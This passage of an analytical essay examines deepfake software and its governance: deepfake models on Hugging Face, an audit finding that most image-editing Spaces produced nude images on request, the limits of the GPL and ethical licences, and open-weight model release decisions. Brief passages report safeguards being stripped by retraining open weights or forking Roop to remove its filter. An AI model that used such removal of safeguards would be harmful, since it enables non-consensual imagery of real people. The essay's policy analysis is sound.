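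The evidence of displacement is clearer for AI models that generate pictures of a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake models on two hosting sites, Hugging Face and Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, though that count does not show how many people downloaded models or what they made with them. Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, citing payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is far fewer than 35,000, so the ban may have reduced the overall supply, but the two counts used different methods and other copies may have gone elsewhere.

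### Tools on central servers

The participant who said that server-based apps could filter pictures was right that this is technically possible. Hugging Face is a test of whether it happens in practice, because it also runs apps, called Spaces, on its own cloud. Visitors upload a picture to a Space and get an edited one back without installing anything, so both the app's creator and Hugging Face could filter the pictures.

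*Unmoderated by Design*, a report by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) for the nonprofit AI Forensics, describes a test of the most popular image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face as of 25 June 2026. The researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked in plain words for a topless version. Seven of the top nine models produced one. Only 3% of the tools had any moderation, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

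The test was small, with one picture and one prompt, and the wider audit excluded private Spaces and relied partly on a language model to judge results. But seven of the nine tools failed even though the researchers used no tricks to get past safeguards, which shows that most of these popular tools lacked even basic protection. In August, AI Forensics said it had built a prototype that automatically found Spaces capable of producing such images. Hugging Face could therefore look for them without waiting for complaints.

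The day after Stan's report, a member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face asking what review a tool had to pass before the public could use it. The letter cites AI Forensics' finding that nearly 7% of sexual requests involved a minor. Infrastructure companies could also intervene. A study described by Cole (2026) in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* names Cloudflare, Google and Proton among the main providers for sites dedicated to abusive deepfakes.

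Governments have started to act against the tools as well as the images. By July 2026 the European Union was moving towards a ban on nudification apps and the UK had taken steps towards one, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. A ban is easier to apply to a service that advertises fake nudes than to a general image editor that can also make them. For the editor, lawmakers have to decide, as GitHub did, whether to judge a tool by its stated purpose or by what it can do.

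Han and colleagues think legislation could help. In February 2024, after a push for a US federal law, members of MrDeepFakes asked the staff what a ban would mean for them. One staff member replied that it would be a chance to do something else without feeling guilty about quitting. This is only one person's remark, but it suggests a law could persuade some skilled people to stop, even if copies of the software remained.

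## What licences can forbid, and who controls use after release

Widder and colleagues did not test whether a licence could reduce misuse of deepfake software. The project they studied used the GPL, and its members did not seriously consider an alternative. The paper's appendix recommends that platforms publicise ethical source licences, which forbid uses their authors consider harmful, and that researchers study the licences' effects. Judging whether such a licence would have helped requires evidence from outside the study, including what the GPL allowed the project to do.

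### What the GPL settled

The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* grants rights that are "irrevocable provided the stated conditions are met", including "unlimited permission to run the unmodified Program". If the project's leaders later adopted a stricter licence, anyone with an older copy could still use, modify and share it under the old terms.

The leaders could not expect every anonymous contributor to agree to a new licence for future versions, so they would have to replace a lot of code. One contributor thought that closing the source in a "moral" way would mean having to "rewrite the whole thing from scratch", which is roughly right. The leaders had already rewritten the code once, around the time they chose the GPL, and that was probably their best chance to choose a different licence.

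Other participants made the GPL sound broader than it is. "Anything that touches GPL code becomes GPL code," one said. People have to use the GPL only when they distribute a program based on GPL code, so a user who changes the software at home need not publish anything. The licence also does not make illegal uses legal. As Stallman notes in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, a free-software licence does not protect someone who uses a program to commit fraud. It would not protect someone who breaks a law against sexual deepfakes either.

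The leaders could not solve the problem by adding a ban on pornography to the GPL. Under section 7 of version 3, a recipient who finds a "further restriction" attached to the licence "may remove that term". Siewicz (2023), in *Protecting free software against confusing additional restrictions*, explains that the Free Software Foundation was worried about authors who advertised a program as GPL software while adding terms that made it non-free. Version 2 had no such clause, and according to Kühn (2026), in *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware*, recipients of a program with contradictory terms had to follow the strictest reading.

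A US court has since read section 7 more narrowly. The database company Neo4j released software under the Affero GPL, which has the same section 7 as the GPL, and added a clause against selling the software. The defendants forked it and deleted the clause. According to the Open Source Initiative's *User beware*, the court held that "you" in the licence means the person who receives the software, so section 7 does not limit what the original licensor may add. The Initiative, which approves open-source licences, points out that the drafters had intended the opposite.

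An appeals court did not overturn this finding, according to *OSI Neo4j PureThink* (2022). Kühn, who was an expert witness for the defence, writes that the case ended in a voluntary dismissal and that no appeals court heard the issue. Both accounts can be true if the earlier appeal left the point undecided. The question may soon come up again, because Nextcloud and IONOS have forked the office software Onlyoffice and removed a requirement to keep its logo, over its maker's objections.

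Even the narrower reading would not help the deepfake project much. Neo4j was licensing its own software, but the project's leaders use other contributors' code under the GPL, which forbids licensees to add further restrictions. Someone writing a new program alone would have more freedom to add them, but the Free Software Foundation objects to its licences being used that way too. Siewicz writes that the foundation can enforce its copyright and trademarks against people who add restrictions to a GNU licence and keep the name.

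### Licences that forbid harm

An author who wants to forbid harmful uses can start with a licence written for that purpose. Ehmke published one, the Hippocratic License, in September 2019 after a dispute that she recounts in *A Six-Month Retrospective on Ethical Open Source* (2020). In that dispute, Seth Vargo, a former employee of the software company Chef, learned that Chef had a contract with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. He deleted open-source tools he had written for Chef's software, and programs that depended on them began to fail. Chef claimed rights over the code, and GitHub restored it under Chef's name within hours.

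An ethical source licence sets conditions before people start using the code, whereas Vargo had tried to withdraw code after others came to depend on it. One such licence on NuGet, a site that distributes software packages, makes the user's rights "subject to the Licensee's ongoing compliance" with a list of ethical standards. One standard forbids a licensee to "infringe upon any person's right to life or security of person". A company that breaks this condition loses its permission to use the software. If it keeps copying the program, the copyright owner can sue for infringement, provided the court accepts that copyright can support such a condition.

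That clause would fit deepfake pornography badly because a court would have to decide whether a fake video violates someone's security of person. According to Corporate Accountability Lab's *Hippocratic License 3.0 (HL 3.0)*, the current design lets developers add standards for particular causes, so a face-swapping project could forbid sexual images made without the consent of the person shown. The design also aims to give victims of human rights violations a right to sue. Without that right, a woman in an abusive video would have to rely on the developers to enforce their licence.

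### The case against use restrictions

Stallman thinks usage conditions would fail, and that they would be wrong even if they worked. He argues that a state that tortures people would ignore a licence forbidding torture, and that its courts would dismiss the developer's lawsuit on national security grounds. The conditions might not be enforceable against private users either, because copyright may not let an author control what people do with a copy. He asks whether readers would want books that restricted how they could use the information inside.

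If courts did enforce the conditions, developers would still disagree about which uses to forbid. Stallman supports medical experiments on animals and would oppose a ban on military use. He imagines licences that forbid using a program for meat, forbid using it only for pork, or allow its use for any vegetable except spinach. A computer system combines hundreds of components, so a user would have to check hundreds of licences before starting a task. He expects most people would give up and buy proprietary software.

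The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source rules out discrimination against people, groups or fields of use. The Initiative explains, in a line Widder quotes in his Stack Overflow article, "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." In their abstract for *Why FOSS Must Be Discrimination Free*, Berkus and Smith argue that these rules are necessary in practice for packaging and distributing software, but deny that they are a moral requirement. The Initiative adds that anyone using software under an unapproved combination of terms needs professional advice, which largely defeats the purpose of a standard licence.

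*Ethics Mess* (2020) replies that the GPL restricts people too, because it forbids distribution except on certain terms. This is true, but complying with the GPL doesn't require anyone to judge whether a user's purpose is good, whereas a ban on human rights violations does. Ethical Source, the organisation behind the Hippocratic License, tries to limit disagreement by taking its standards from international agreements that most countries have accepted. This would rule out bans based on personal dislikes, but it would not settle arguments about war, because governments that signed the same treaties disagree about which wars are lawful.

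Having many different licences is a much bigger problem for components than for finished programs. A library for reading image files may be used in thousands of products, and a restriction on it would affect all of them. Few products are likely to depend on a face-swapping application, so a satirist who wanted to use one would only need to read its licence.

Stallman's moral objection is also weaker here. He compares software to a pen, whose maker should have no power over what people write, and names text editors, compilers and operating-system kernels as similar tools, but a face-swapper has far fewer uses. He also accepts that developers decide what their programs can do and needn't write features that lend themselves to activities they disapprove of. By his own standard, the deepfake project's leaders could have declined to improve a feature that mostly helped abusers, even though they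 could not forbid anyone to use it.

Opinion within open source is divided. In March 2020, Ehmke and a colleague, Tobie Langel, stood for the Open Source Initiative's board on a platform of ethical reform. They lost, but Ehmke reports that 35% of voting members supported them.

### Anonymous users and companies

Ehmke's main reply to the objection that nobody would obey such a licence is that companies would. She told Widder that "these companies and their lawyers care very much about what a license says", and he writes in Stack Overflow that his own experience with technology companies' lawyers confirms this. He accepts that the anonymous users of the deepfake software might have ignored a ban. But he compares licences to computer security, where no measure stops every attack and professionals first address the weaknesses that attackers are most likely to exploit or that would do the most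 damage.

If the deepfake project had banned non-consensual sexual imagery from the start, a man could still have downloaded the software, made a video of a colleague and posted it under a false name. To enforce the ban, the developers would have to find the video and show that their program made it, although it might carry no trace of the software. They would then have to identify him, perhaps by asking a court to order the site to hand over its records. If the site kept none, or ignored foreign courts, the case would end there. Even if the developers won, he could switch to another face-swapper, and copies of the video would remain online. The colleague might do better with her own claim under a law against such images, which would apply whatever the licence allowed.

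Staff at an advertising agency that wants to put an actor's face in a commercial without permission may need approval to install the software, and a lawyer can read the licence first. ScanCode, a database of software licences, classifies Ethical Source's *Hippocratic License v3.0* (2021) as "Free Restricted", so a routine check could flag it. The agency might then abandon the idea without anyone having to sue. If it went ahead, the commercial would be public, so the developers would know whom to sue.

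The Neo4j ruling gives this view some support, because a US court held companies to a restriction that the licensor had added to an open-source licence. But the restriction protected the sales of a business that could pay for years of litigation. Volunteers might not be able to, and companies would have less reason to fear a licence if the volunteers who issued it couldn't afford to enforce it.

A cautious lawyer might also reject the software for harmless work, and the project would lose a legitimate user. Or the agency might make the same commercial with a rival program that has no such restrictions, in which case the licence would prevent no harm. Ehmke told Widder that in ethical source, a program's effects on people matter more than how many companies adopt it. That answers the objection about lost users, but not the one about rival programs.

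Restrictions on widely used components would be harder to avoid. In January 2020, Ehmke's group launched a website listing thousands of open-source libraries used by Palantir, a contractor that supplied software to ICE. If many of those libraries had licences forbidding work for ICE, Palantir would have had to replace the code or change what it did. But this leverage depends on many libraries each carrying their own restrictions, which is what worries Stallman. A company that writes software for hospitals also relies on many libraries, and would have to check the licence of each one.

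### Use restrictions on AI models

AI developers adapted the idea for trained models. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), Contractor, McDuff and colleagues argued that developers should use licences to place legally enforceable conditions on how people use their code and models. In *Stronger Together* (2023), Pistilli, Jernite and their two co-authors describe these Responsible AI Licenses as a reaction to the misuse of AI. They think the licences work best alongside documentation such as model cards, which describe what a model is for and where it fails. All four worked for Hugging Face, which hosts many such models.

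A model card could help a well-meaning company understand what a general ban means in practice, but it would do little to stop someone who knowingly breaks the rules. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a licence of this kind, yet one commenter told GitHub that people commonly used the model for deepfakes.

The licences usually require anyone who shares a modified model to pass the restrictions on, much as the GPL requires people to pass on its freedoms. Developers often don't. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from models to the applications built with them. In 35.5% of model-to-application steps, the application's developers dropped restrictive terms by choosing a permissive licence. That does not make the restrictions legally void, and the study did not measure harmful use. But a company likely to obey the restrictions would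 not see them if it checked only the application's licence.

Governments may require developers to keep some control. California's AI Transparency Act includes requirements to terminate licences. GitHub opposes these requirements as contrary to the principles of open-source licensing. Kühn (2026) calls that position mistaken in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. The GPL ends a user's rights if he breaks its conditions, but those conditions do not forbid harmful use. A developer who had to end a user's rights because of what he did with a model would therefore need a different licence or some other legal basis.

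### Control by contract

Widder and colleagues use the term "downstream control assumption" for the belief that whoever produces software can control, know or at least foresee how others will use it. They find that much of the advice on ethical AI relies on this assumption. A guide to responsible use of TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine-learning library, tells developers to begin by asking, "Who am I building this for? How are they going to use it?" The deepfake project's developers could describe some of their users but did not know most of them.

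Google supplied AI that could improve the targeting of drone strikes to Project Maven, a US military programme. In 2018, after employees protested, the company decided not to renew the contract. Widder and colleagues call this decision politically fraught but procedurally easy, because Google had an agreement with one organisation and a legal right to let it lapse. Google also knew its customer and could check how often its software mislabelled images where the military meant to use it. It had no such control over TensorFlow, which the military could download like anyone else.

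This control has an effect only if a company chooses to use it. Google had agreed to work on Project Maven and withdrew only after its staff objected. Widder told the Open Source Initiative that large technology companies have a lot of power over how people use their products, "even when they perhaps don't want to acknowledge that". He also thought that the project had since resumed in some form. If so, Google's withdrawal ended only its own part in the work, as the deepfake developers expected would happen if they quit.

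The assumption combines three abilities that the deepfake developers had to very different degrees. They could not control how people used the software and knew little about that use, but they could foresee misuse, since they had written rules against it. Their lack of control is a good reason not to blame them for failing to stop a particular user, but it does not excuse them from considering an obvious misuse before they release an improvement, because they still decide whether to release it.

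### Open-weight models

The same is true of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once people have copies, the developer cannot recall the copies or see how they are used. People can also retrain the model, which may weaken or remove its safeguards, just as programmers removed the filter from forks of Roop. A company that has released the weights therefore has to rely on the precautions it took before release.

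A project can decide what its model learns. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from a language model's training data. The resulting models were much harder to teach this material later than models whose developers had added safeguards after training. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with a question, so the method delays misuse but does not rule it out. It also suits knowledge better than general skills. A face-swapper needs the same skill for a parody as for an abusive video, so there may be no harmful part of the training data to leave out.

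The largest difference between leading AI models and the deepfake project is the resources needed to build them. A few volunteers could write a face-swapper from an algorithm that was already public, and several groups did. Training a leading AI model takes far more money, computing power and expertise, so few organisations can do it. If one of them withholds its weights, the public may have to wait months or longer for a comparable model. "Others would build it anyway" is therefore a weaker excuse for an organisation that is first to release a new capability than it was for the volunteers.

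The excuse is stronger once a rival has released something similar, and a developer can test whether this has happened. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and were at most slightly ahead of existing open-weight models in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

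This argument is more careful than the deepfake developers' because OpenAI measured what its model would add to the alternatives. But if every company compares its model only with the last one released, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk while the total risk keeps growing. A fixed limit on the capabilities of open models would avoid this, but if only one company kept to it, a rival might release the more dangerous model instead.

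High training costs also limit only who can make the original model. Adapting one to imitate a particular person is cheap, so users could produce the many deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. The people who make these adaptations are as easy to replace as the volunteers on a face-swapping project, so persuading one to stop would achieve little. The company that trains the original model has much more influence, but it loses most of that influence once the weights are public.
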